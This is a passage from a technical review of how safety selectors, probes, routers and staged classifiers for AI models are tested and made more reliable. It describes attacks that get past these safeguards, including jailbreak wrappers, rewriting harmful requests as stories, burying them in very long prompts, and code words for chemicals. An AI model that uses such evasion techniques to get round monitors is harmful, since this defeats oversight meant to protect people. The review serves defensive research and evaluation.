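Researchers found a similar problem earlier in image classifiers, where tiny changes to an image's pixels can produce the wrong label. The usual defence, adversarial training, includes such altered images in the training data. In an MoE classifier, an altered image can make the router select an unsuitable expert, or it can make the expert itself give the wrong label.

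*Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary adversarial training works poorly on mixture-of-experts (MoE) convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the MoE classifier labelled 45.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 48.1% for a plain network the size of a single path through the MoE.

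To find out why, Chen and colleagues trained the routers alone. About 76% of attacks then failed to change the route, but more than half of those still produced a wrong label. Training the experts afterwards improved the overall result but made the routes easier to change again. They therefore alternated, updating the routers with the experts fixed and then the experts with the routers fixed. This raised accuracy on attacked images to 51.8%, slightly above the 50.1% of the full-size plain network, with less than a third of the computation per image. RASA later used a similar alternation to train language models to refuse.

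Robust training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) tries to avoid this by pairing a standard MoE model with a robust one and training them jointly.

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested adversarially trained image classifiers by switching off the gate and sending every image to the same expert. In three of five versions trained with one common method for balancing the experts' workloads, some single experts labelled attacked images more accurately than the full model with its gate. The gate generally helped on normal images, but it did not reliably choose the most robust expert for attacked ones. Adversarially trained models were generally more robust with a different balancing method.

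Input text can also influence expert routing in MoE language models, as it did in the adaptive attack on RASA. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works on robustness certificates that account for this. A robustness certificate is a statement that changing up to a certain number of words will not alter a model's classification. Existing methods assume that the same network processes every version of the input, but an edited input may be routed to different experts. When three MoE models classified film reviews as positive or negative, standard attacks broke 33% to 39% of the certificates that existing methods had issued for them.

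CertMoE first checks that altered inputs would use only experts from a limited pool, then that the classification is stable when the model is restricted to that pool. Attacks broke at most 12% of its certificates, and none on one of the models. However, it could certify only 22% to 64% of the reviews, compared with 86% to 96% for the older methods. When Wang and colleagues required exactly the same experts instead of allowing a pool, they could certify none. The tests used 100 inputs per dataset and covered only classification, so the method does not yet guarantee that a model will keep refusing a harmful request when someone rewords it.

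## Failures that go unnoticed and how to test a selector

Selectors also fail when nobody is attacking them, and the developer may see no sign of it. The best-documented example is a gate that Xun tested in August 2026, which never fired on the cases that needed it. Xun preregistered the study, fixing the thresholds, the success criteria and the wording of the possible conclusions before collecting the data.

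### A gate that passed calibration and then stayed silent

The model was a small transformer, with 25.7 million parameters, trained on artificial causal problems. In each problem, or "world", several numerical variables influence one another according to hidden rules. The model reads four records from the world and predicts what Y will be if someone sets X to a given value. In the difficult worlds, a hidden variable affects both X and Y, so the observed correlation between them has the opposite sign to the true effect. Similarly, a helpful drug can look harmful if doctors give it mainly to their sickest patients, because the people who take it die more often than those who don't.

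An earlier paper, *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026), showed that such a model tends to copy the sign of the correlation. With only observational records in the prompt, its answers had the wrong sign in 29 of 50 difficult worlds. Erasing the observational records from prompts that also contained experimental ones mostly restored the right sign, so the model had an ability it wasn't using. The August study tested whether adding a vector to the model's activations could bring out this ability, with a gate to limit the intervention to difficult worlds. The task is unrelated to safety, but the system has the same parts as a steering safeguard.

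The gate was a linear probe, calibrated on 40 worlds split into groups of 24, 8 and 8. In validation it never fired on a world that didn't need the intervention, and it fired on half of those that did. This is weak evidence of a cautious but working gate, because only nine of the 40 worlds needed the intervention. A group of eight would contain about two of them, so "half" may mean a single world.

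| Held-out worlds | Answers generated | Times the gate fired |
|---|---|---|
| 40 that did not need the intervention | 640 in each of three runs | 44, 44 and 47 (6.9% to 7.3%) |
| 50 that needed it | 2,400 in total | 0 |

The preregistered limit for false alarms was 2%. Xun's explanation is that the probe had learned what the unusual calibration worlds looked like rather than which worlds need help.

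The first interpretation in Xun's log, that "the injection perturbs behavior without benefit", was wrong. It was based on the system getting the sign wrong in 25 of the 27 test worlds with a negative true effect. Records for individual answers then showed that the intervention had never run in those worlds, so all 25 errors came from the unmodified model. A team that trusted the first interpretation might have spent months improving the vector, which could not have changed any answer in those worlds unless the gate triggered the intervention.

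To find out whether the vector would have worked, Xun removed the gate and intervened on every input. The analysis fitted a line to the model's answers,

$$\text{predicted effect} = a \times \text{true effect} + b$$

where a perfect model has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and a large $b$ reflects the pull of the misleading correlation. The plan required $b$ to fall to 0.08 or less.

| Strength of the intervention | $b$ | $a$ |
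|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| Half | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| Full | 0.264 | 0.572 |

At full strength, $b$ was still more than three times the limit and $a$ had moved further from 1, so the intervention was also too weak. But Xun had chosen a good place to intervene. In a separate experiment, replacing the activations there with ones from a version of the problem that the model handled correctly produced 89% of the desired change. This method can't be used in deployment because it requires the correct activations in advance.

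The study covers one tiny model, one artificial task and one simple probe with very little calibration data, so its rates can't be used to predict those in a chatbot. A probe calibrated on examples more like the test worlds might have worked. Xun suggests only that the gate and the intervention may fail for separate reasons in other settings too. Still, this one case shows that a gate can pass calibration, leave ordinary behaviour intact and never run where it is needed.

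Silent checks also occur in real products. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 automatic checks on a deployed AI agent that builds interactive content on request. Three never fired on the sampled builds. One, meant to detect blank screens, missed all 90 blank builds in a human-labelled set.

### Two trigger rates instead of one

Xun recommends that developers report how often a gate fires on the inputs it is meant for. An overall trigger rate would not have exposed the problem, because the gate fired on 3.1% of all 4,320 held-out answers, which could easily pass for selective behavior. The report needs separate rates for inputs that need the safeguard and inputs that don't, with the counts behind each.

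Reporting only false positives can be worse than reporting nothing, because a gate can reduce them by flagging fewer cases. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), AI agents repeatedly revised a screening step in a credit pipeline. In one condition where their changes went live without an independent test, the false-positive rate fell to that of an ideal screen, but the screen missed an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged.

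High recall alone is just as uninformative. One of Xu's checks fired on 174 of 175 broken builds, but also on all 175 acceptable ones. Xu therefore subtracts the rate at which a check fires on acceptable builds from the rate at which it fires on broken ones. The best check fired on 27% of broken builds and 5% of acceptable ones, a difference of 22 percentage points. For nine of the 13 checks, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

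The log should also distinguish a check that ran without firing from one that didn't run. Xu's system recorded both as a pass. When a build seemed unsafe to probe, the system skipped most of the checks that load it in a browser. This happened with 144 of 895 broken builds and only 1 of 972 acceptable ones, so no check that was skipped this way could catch more than about 84% of broken builds. A safety classifier that timed out on very long prompts would have the same problem if the log recorded a timeout as "safe".

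Both rates should be measured on kinds of input not used to build the gate. Kwon and colleagues found the failures of older steering gates by testing them on such input.

### Four runs that assign the blame

When a safeguarded system gives an unsafe answer, the selector, the intervention or both may be at fault. A team can find out which by running the same test inputs through four versions of the system: one with the selector as built, one with the intervention always on, one with it always off, and one with a perfect selector that uses the test labels to decide when to intervene.

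With the invented figures from earlier (a recall of 90%, false alarms on 2% of harmless requests, and safe responses to 99% of harmful requests with the intervention and 40% without it), the runs might give these results:

| Run | Harmful requests answered safely | Harmless requests answered properly |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | 40.0% | 99.0% |
| Always on | 99.0% | 30.0% |
| Selector as built | 93.1% | 97.6% |
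| Perfect selector | 99.0% | 99.0% |

On harmful requests, the selector's errors account for 5.9 lost points (99.0 minus 93.1), and the intervention's own failures account for the last point. On harmless requests, the selector accounts for 1.4 lost points, and the remaining point was already missing with the safeguard off. The always-on run shows why the system needs a selector.

The comparison is most useful when the overall result is bad. As built, the systems below score similarly, but they need different repairs. The figures cover only harmful requests.

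| System | Always off | As built | Perfect selector | Lost to the selector | Lost to the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate catches 10%, strong intervention | 40% | 46% | 99% | 53 points | 1 point |
| Gate catches 90%, weak intervention | 40% | 46% | 47% | 1 point | 53 points |
| Gate catches nothing, weak intervention | 40% | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 50 points |

The last row resembles Xun's system. A perfect intervention there would gain nothing until someone repaired the gate, even though the split appears to attribute most of the loss to the intervention. The sizes of the losses therefore don't determine which repair should come first.

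A "perfect" selector can also be defined by either labels or outcomes. By labels, it turns the safeguard on for every harmful request; by outcomes, it does so only where the safeguard improves the answer. The outcome-based definition gives a higher upper bound on performance if the safeguard sometimes makes answers worse. To measure that bound, the team has to run every input with and without the safeguard. If the model's answers vary at random, picking the better of two answers inflates the score by chance, so the team should use one set of runs to decide when to turn the safeguard on and another to score those decisions.

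Published studies usually include only some of the four runs. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) compares gated and always-on versions of an intervention in models that use tools. On Gemma-2-9B, the always-on version corrected 21 wrong decisions and broke 4 right ones, while the gated version corrected 17 and broke 1. The gate is worth having only if breaking a right decision is worse than leaving a wrong one uncorrected.

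*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares a perfect selector with a real one for choosing which answer to steer an early version of the model Pythia-1.4B towards. Steering repaired 239 of 298 wrong answers when given the correct target, but only 56 when a probe chose the target, so most of the shortfall came from selection. Even the count of 56 is misleading, because accuracy over all 400 questions fell from 25.5% to 23.8%. If both figures describe the same run, steering must have spoiled about 63 of the 102 answers that had been right.

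Another approach is to keep the selector fixed and change the intervention. *BarrierSteer* (2026) does this on Gemma-2-9B, where 19.5% of attacks produced harmful answers without a defence. The same learned detector decided when to apply each of three interventions. Adding a fixed vector lowered the rate to 18.2%, removing a fixed direction lowered it to 12.5%, and the paper's own method of calculating a new correction for each activation lowered it to zero. The detector therefore can't have been the main obstacle for the two fixed methods. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) similarly reports that one direction perfectly separated real from made-up items, but a different direction changed the model's behaviour.

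A robotics study, *Think Only When Needed* (2026), reports nearly the full set of comparisons. The robot's controller succeeded 91.81% of the time without an optional slow processing step and 1.53 percentage points less often with the step always on. A learned selector kept success at 91.81%, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because it used the step in only 2 of 36 held-out groups of tasks. Another selector never used it. In a separate test, a selector with access to the benchmark's information halved the use of the step without losing any successes, so a better selector could have saved time.

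An MoE router has no "off" setting, so the equivalent is to make it use a chosen set of experts, as in the test that restored RASA's original routes. For a router that chooses among whole models, comparing Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.1 was a rough version of comparing the always-off setting with the system as built.

### Changes that should and should not matter

A selector may score well on a test because it relies on a feature that happens to accompany harm in that test, such as an odd format. Matched pairs of inputs can reveal this. The two inputs differ in one feature, and the tester knows in advance whether that difference should change the selector's decision.

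*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) ran such a test on 19 systems that screen prompts. It wrapped 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in the same kinds of jailbreak, such as role play, encodings and invented scenarios. A good detector of harm should flag only the harmful ones. The median false-alarm rate on the harmless requests was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. Averaged over this and three other jailbreak datasets, the commercial product Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts, which would have ranked it first in a test with only harmful prompts, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

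Scoring whole pairs makes the problem easier to see, because a detector that reacts only to the wrapper gets half of the individual items right but never both members of a pair.

Pairs can also test whether a decision changes when it should. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) includes 24 hand-written situations for AI agents in areas such as payments and industrial control. In each one, caution is correct until a newly observed fact changes the right decision. The set is too small to establish a failure rate, but people could check every item by hand.

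Paraphrases test the opposite property, since rewording a request should not change the decision. They can also expose a flaw in the test itself. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their harmful prompts with a Mistral model, and a small Mistral model then detected a suspiciously high 97% of all the harmful prompts. After a different model paraphrased the generated prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. The small model had apparently recognised the writing style of a related model.

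Translation needs more checking, because a bad translation may no longer contain a harmful request. The test would then count a miss when the selector was right to ignore it. Waibl and colleagues discarded 74 translations into less common languages that still failed their quality check after five attempts. Someone has to confirm that each altered request keeps its meaning, or the results will include translation errors as well as selector errors.

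Long inputs and conversations deserve separate tests, because harmless text can dilute the signal or the harmful aim may emerge only gradually. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a request for help in a cyberattack placed before, after or within ordinary code. They also used conversations that began innocently and turned malicious over several turns. The table compares an existing type of probe with the one they selected for further work.

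| | Existing attention probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary very long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Overall weighted error | 3.5% | 2.6% |

### Worst results as well as averages

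The overall errors in the last row differ by less than one percentage point, although one probe missed nearly nine in ten attacks in very long prompts and the other missed about one in 33. This gap has little effect on the overall figure because false alarms on ordinary traffic get ten times the weight of missed attacks. That weighting is sensible for choosing a threshold when attacks are rare, but it is a poor guide to security because an attacker can make a prompt very long by pasting the request into a large codebase. A developer should therefore set a maximum miss rate for each important group of inputs (each language, subject, length and disguise) and fail the selector if it exceeds the limit in any group.

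Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, apply this idea to activation steering. They test steering that is always on, so their "gates" are stages of the test and not selectors, but the procedure would suit selectors too. They choose one steering strength on separate data and keep it for every later test, much as a deployed system would. The method must then pass three stages:

- On normal inputs, steering must give the desired answer an average probability of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Two further conditions cover accuracy and consistency.
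- General ability must not fall by more than two percentage points.
- When the testers disturb the prompt, the method must retain at least 80% of its normal score in the worst case.

The disturbances include giving the model a role, relabelling the options from letters to numbers, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Retention is the average probability of the desired answer under the disturbance, divided by its average probability on normal inputs. The table shows results for steering towards refusal with two vectors, one taken from the average difference between contrasting examples and the other from a trained classifier.

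| Model | Difference vector: mean retention | Worst | Classifier vector: mean retention | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.920 | 0.662 | 0.872 | 0.662 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.949 | 0.640 | 0.976 | 0.653 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.881 | 0.758 | 0.918 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.951 | 0.828 | 0.922 | 0.719 |

All eight combinations failed the first stage. The difference vector passed the ability stage on every model, while the classifier vector passed it on none. Only the difference vector on Gemma passed the robustness stage. On Llama-2-13B, Base64 cut the classifier vector's score from 0.75 to 0.49, but the vector kept 97.6% of its score on average because changing the role or the option labels raised the score.

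The single pass came from the difference vector on Gemma, which scored only 0.58 on normal inputs and 0.48 with Base64. The questions have two options, so guessing gives about 0.5. The vector passed because its score had little room to fall, so this measure favors weak methods. Ding and colleagues partly guard against this by also requiring good control on normal inputs, a test the same combination failed. For a selector, it would be better to report recall and false alarms under each disturbance, at the fixed threshold, than a ratio. The models are also old, so the results are better evidence of the procedure's value than of how current steering performs.

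### Attackers who know the selector

A fixed list of disguises measures resistance only to known attacks. Testers should also attack the selector with different levels of access: none, its decisions only, its scores, and its weights. They should report results for every level, because more access doesn't always produce a stronger attack. In the RerouteGuard study, one router withstood attackers who could see its scores but was more easily misled by attackers with no access.

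The rewritten attacks in Kramár and colleagues' test required little knowledge. A Gemini model turned each request into a story in one attempt, and the selected probe missed 42.5% of the stories, about five times its miss rate for short attacks in plain form. A more elaborate version, which gave the attacking model feedback on whether each attempt had worked, was not significantly better. The team used an automated grader to check that the model's answer to each story was still harmful, because otherwise an attack could succeed by turning a dangerous request into a harmless one.

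The number of attempts matters as much as the method. If each rewording independently has a 1% chance of getting past the selector, someone who tries 100 rewordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The test report should therefore state how many attempts each attacker had, how many harmful requests got through at least once, and the average success rate per attempt.

### How many test cases are enough

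A test with no misses doesn't prove a miss rate of zero. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the limit $3/n$ comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A perfect result on 300 harmful cases therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% requires a perfect result on 3,000 cases. If the selector misses one case, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6% for 300 cases. The same arithmetic works for any event that never happened in a test. Xu's blank-screen check caught none of 90 cases, so its recall is probably below 3.3%.

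Test cases must be independent, and in many tests they are not. A selector that misses one paraphrase of a request will often miss the others, so ten paraphrases of each of 30 requests do not amount to 300 independent cases. Xun's 2,400 answers came from only 50 worlds. Treating the answers as independent would put the gate's recall below 0.13%, but counting worlds gives an upper limit of about 6%, which is the safer claim.

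Setting a separate limit for each group requires more test cases. To support a 1% limit in each of ten languages, a tester needs 300 harmful cases per language, or 3,000 in all. To be 95% confident that all ten limits hold at once, the tester needs about 530 per language. The threshold must also stay fixed during the test. If a team lowers it until every test case triggers the gate, that guarantees zero misses and the formula no longer applies.

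Even a valid limit covers only inputs like those in the test, so it doesn't apply to a new disguise or to an attacker who searches for the selector's weak points.

### Why live traffic hides misses

An operator can easily count how often a deployed selector fires, but that count, like Fable 5's launch figure, is a poor measure of what the selector misses. If the gate in the earlier illustration, which fired 20,880 times in a million requests, suddenly stopped catching harmful requests, the count would drop by only 4%, which could be mistaken for normal daily variation.

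Statistics can't recover the missing information from the count alone. If $q$ is the share of traffic that the gate flags, $r$ its recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, the true share of harmful requests is

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

With $q$ at 2.088%, $r$ at 90% and $f$ at 2%, the formula correctly gives 0.1%. But if the operator believes the false-positive rate is 2.05% instead of 2%, the estimate falls by more than half, and at 2.1% it becomes negative. The formula also requires the recall, which the operator wants to know in the first place.

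The formula cannot be used if a gate never fires. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its quality gate flagged none of the conversations in one batch of 100 simulations, but human review confirmed 23 separate defects. This was partly because the gate was not set up to receive an AI judge's notes, a fault that testing the judge alone would not have revealed. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes reached the gate, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

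Seeded test cases can find such faults. The operator sends known harmful requests through the complete live system from marked accounts and checks whether the safeguard runs. Because the operator knows the right decision for each case, they can measure recall directly. The tests can also reveal a broken connection, a skipped check or a threshold that someone changed by mistake. However, they cover only the kinds of harm that the operator thought of.

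Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, used seeded attacks to test a monitor for a safety classifier. The monitor uses probes on the classifier's activations to estimate how often the classifier's decisions are wrong, rather than counting blocks. They added ten kinds of harmful content, one at a time, to a stream of clean traffic, steadily raising the harmful share from zero towards 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but the median harmful share at the first alarm was 11.5%, by which point about 420 harmful items had arrived. A monitor of this kind could catch a large wave of attacks, but probably not one skilled person sending a few requests a week.

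To find unfamiliar misses, someone has to review traffic that the selector let through. Random sampling is slow when harm is rare. In the illustration, the gate passes 979,120 requests, of which 100 are harmful, so a reviewer would need to read about 29,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing requests that scored just below the threshold can be faster. If the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests contained half the misses, about 1,200 reviews would give the same chance. But a gate like Xun's might give the inputs it misses very low scores, so part of the sample should still be random. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator must give more weight to misses from groups sampled at a lower rate.

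Human reviewers miss defects too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators examine the same 80 conversations without seeing the automated results. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. A single reviewer would therefore probably have undercounted the defects, and the same error in a safety audit would make the selector look better than it is.

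## Ways to make a selector more reliable

If tests show that a selector misses too many harmful requests, the simplest fix is to lower its threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Better fixes add a second check, so that a false alarm does little harm, or limit the damage when the selector is wrong.

### A cheap detector backed by a stronger one

In a staged design, a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate classifier. Anthropic adopted this design after its first attempt used a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original classifiers, which apply a written set of rules, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations.

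*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this older design with three successors. Human attackers tried to get answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

| System | Compute relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
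|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The first improvement was to have the classifier read the request as well as the output. Attackers had told the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, and a classifier that saw only the output couldn't tell what the names stood for. Reading both made such tricks harder but took 50% more compute. Running classifiers in stages then reduced the compute needed.

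In the final system, a linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it writes and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{probe} + 0.45\,z_{classifier}$$

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the queries the probe had escalated. The false-refusal rate was at most 0.05%, and presumably lower because some of the flags would have been correct. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute.

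The savings are better established than the gain in robustness. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the two-classifier version. If the two systems were equally robust, 198,000 attempts would still turn up at most one vulnerability nearly half the time. Staging also explains less of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to, because the team's own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

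To limit false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. They also gave more weight to the tokens that the probe rated most harmful. Without this weighting, a probe trained on whole-exchange labels would learn to give high harm scores to the harmless opening of an answer that later became dangerous. Removing either technique let more attacks through.

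Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses the same arrangement for hacking requests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that checks every request and a second model that judges whatever the probe flags. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that these safeguards block far less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, with nearly the same coverage of harmful requests. Part of the drop in blocked requests comes from a rule change, because Anthropic also decided to permit searches for vulnerabilities in source code. In about 100 hours of attacks, one outside team completed one of the test tasks, using a prompt written specifically for that task.

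### What the first stage misses

The second classifier never sees a harmful request that the first stage lets through. If $r_1$ is the first stage's recall and $r_2$ is the second stage's recall on the harmful requests it receives, a system that blocks only after both stages has a recall of

$$R = r_1 r_2$$

With $r_1$ at 0.80 and $r_2$ at 0.99, $R$ is 0.79, and even a perfect second stage would raise it only to 0.80. With $r_1$ at 0.98 and $r_2$ at 0.95, $R$ is 0.93. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold, since its false alarms use some compute but usually don't reach the user.

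For their two-classifier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal attack exercises. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier, which used three times as much compute per exchange. The first classifier still used 77% of the total compute because it ran on every exchange, so escalating 20% of traffic would have raised the total by only about 23%. When a probe that needs almost no compute replaces the first classifier, the total is much smaller, but the second classifier accounts for almost all of it, so doubling the escalation rate would nearly double the total.

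High recall on known attacks does not guarantee high recall on new ones. To reduce this risk, the first stage can look for a topic instead of an attack. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the probe escalates traffic that it flags as related to cybersecurity, and OpenAI has used a similar first-stage filter for biology. Pretending to have good intentions does not help an attacker get past a topic filter, so the attacker has to disguise the subject itself. However, a cybersecurity filter may escalate a great deal of ordinary work on a service used mostly by programmers.

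### Detectors with different blind spots

Combining detectors that make different mistakes can help, but the benefit depends on how the system combines them. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful requests. The table gives the share that the combined system misses.

| Rule for blocking | Errors independent | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either detector fires | 1% | 10% |
| Block only if both fire | 19% | 10% |

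Using two different kinds of detector improves recall if an alarm from either one is enough. If both must fire, the variety removes false alarms but adds misses, which is another reason to set the first threshold low in a staged system.

Averaging the scores is a compromise, because a confident score from one detector can outweigh an uncertain score from another. When Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a probe combined with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The team chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. In the deployed system, this advantage applies only to exchanges that the probe escalates.

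Developers should measure how often their detectors fail on the same inputs, since correlated failures can cancel most of the benefit of using more than one. An added detector, such as RerouteGuard's, also introduces its own errors.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Developers often try several thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one that works best, but its results may be partly due to luck. Conformal methods account for this by choosing the threshold on a separate calibration set, with enough margin that a stated limit on errors holds for new inputs. The limit holds even if the selector's scores are poor estimates of probability, although poor scores make the threshold more cautious.

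The methods differ in what they limit. Uddin and Bauer compare their router with CP-Router, C3PO and *RACER* (2026). *RACER* adds risk control to an existing router after training.

| Method | What it bounds | What the bound leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CP-Router | Coverage: how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one, over all queries | How often a model fails on the queries it receives |
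| RACER | Expected risk: the average loss from poor routing | How far one unlucky calibration could exceed that average |
| C3PO | Cost: the probability of exceeding a budget | The quality of the answers |
| Uddin and Bauer | Failures among routed queries: how often the cheap model fails where the expensive one would have succeeded | Failure rates in particular groups of queries |

Suppose a router sends 100 of 1,000 queries to the cheap model, which fails on 30 of them. These failures are 3% of all queries but 30% of those the cheap model received, so a 5% limit on failures across all queries would permit a very bad router.

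The same problem is worse for a safety gate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a gate that never fires misses every harmful request, but those misses are only 0.1% of all requests and easily satisfy a 1% limit. The limit therefore has to apply to the share of harmful requests that the gate misses.

For example, a team fixes a gate's threshold, runs it on 1,000 independent harmful requests and counts five misses. The observed miss rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Uddin and Bauer use, finds the miss rate $u$ at which five or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

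$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{1000}{i}u^i(1-u)^{1000-i} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 1.05%, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1.1%, but not that it is below 1%. With four misses, the limit would have been about 0.91%.

This calculation assumes that the team fixed the threshold beforehand. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that the calculation also works for routing with two fixed thresholds. Searching for a threshold on the calibration data requires more care. Uddin and Bauer look for the lowest threshold that meets the limit, which is safe if the failure rate never rises as the threshold increases. They found that the rate did not rise in more than 99% of the steps up to the chosen threshold. A stricter search would start from the most cautious threshold and relax it step by step.

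The extra margin reduces the savings. On school mathematics, Uddin and Bauer allowed up to 30% of hand-offs to be bad. Their router sent 36.7% of queries to the cheap model, and 28.0% of these hand-offs were bad. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way sent 59.6%, but 31.7% of these were bad, which exceeded the limit. Keeping within the limit lowered the cost saving from 58% to 35%.

Some targets are out of reach. *CopRoute* (2026), which allows for models failing on the same queries, gives a simple condition. If every model in the pool fails on $c$ of $n$ calibration queries, the data can certify a target risk $\alpha$ only if

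$$\frac{c+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 1,000 queries and a target of 1%, the whole pool may fail together on at most nine queries. This limit is looser than the four misses Clopper–Pearson allows because conditions of this form are normally used to guarantee average risk rather than to give 95% confidence.

Abstaining, or refusing to answer, can lower the risk further. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that a system whose error rate $\mu$ exceeds the target $\alpha$ must abstain on at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of inputs if a single error can incur the full loss of 1. To meet a 5% target, a system that is wrong 10% of the time must abstain on at least 5.3% of inputs. A selector that ranks its cases badly will have to abstain on more.

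### When the guarantee lapses

These guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and future inputs must be like random draws from the same collection. A new product feature, a new language or a model update can break this condition even if the threshold stays the same. Kwon and colleagues give a clear example in which CAST's gate received mathematics questions unlike the harmless prompts in its calibration set.

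An attacker breaks the condition deliberately. In the earlier illustration, the gate missed 10% of harmful requests on average but 55% of disguised ones. If it missed 100 of 1,000 calibration cases with the same mixture, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 12%. That limit would not apply to an attacker who always used the disguise, and more calibration data would only narrow the estimate for the original mixture.

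Even without an attacker, a guarantee about the average failure rate may not hold for every group of queries. Uddin and Bauer warn that queries on a particular subject may fail more often than the overall limit allows. *RouteNLP* (2026) raises the same problem for individual queries. Its calibration used 500 examples for each task and model tier. The observed violation rate was 4.2%, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 6.6%, so the true rate could have exceeded the 5% target. The paper recommends using conformal thresholds as a starting point and monitoring the system in service.

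Separate guarantees for each stage may not cover the whole system. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses this problem. Suppose each of two stages misses at most 1% of the harmful requests it receives, with 95% confidence in each limit. If the system catches a request only when both stages flag it, the simplest way to combine these limits gives a miss rate of at most 2%, with 90% confidence. Testing the complete system on one set of cases would usually support a stronger claim.

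### Steering without a switch

Any gate with a hard threshold has a weak spot near it, where a tiny change in score turns the whole safeguard on or off. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the gate with a single transformation that runs on every input but should have almost no effect on harmless ones:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde{\Delta}\,P\,h$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. The matrix $P$ removes the part of $h$ that lies in directions typical of harmless prompts, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ turns the rest into a push towards refusal.

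Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and harmless prompts always produce vectors such as (5, 0). $P$ then keeps only the second number, so (5, 0) becomes (0, 0) and the model receives no steering. If harmful prompts produce (3, 2), $P$ leaves (0, 2), which $\tilde{\Delta}$ has learned to turn into the full refusal vector $r$. A prompt that produces (5, 0.5) would receive a quarter of $r$.

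To build $P$, Sheng and colleagues collected activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. They wanted

$$P H_b = 0$$

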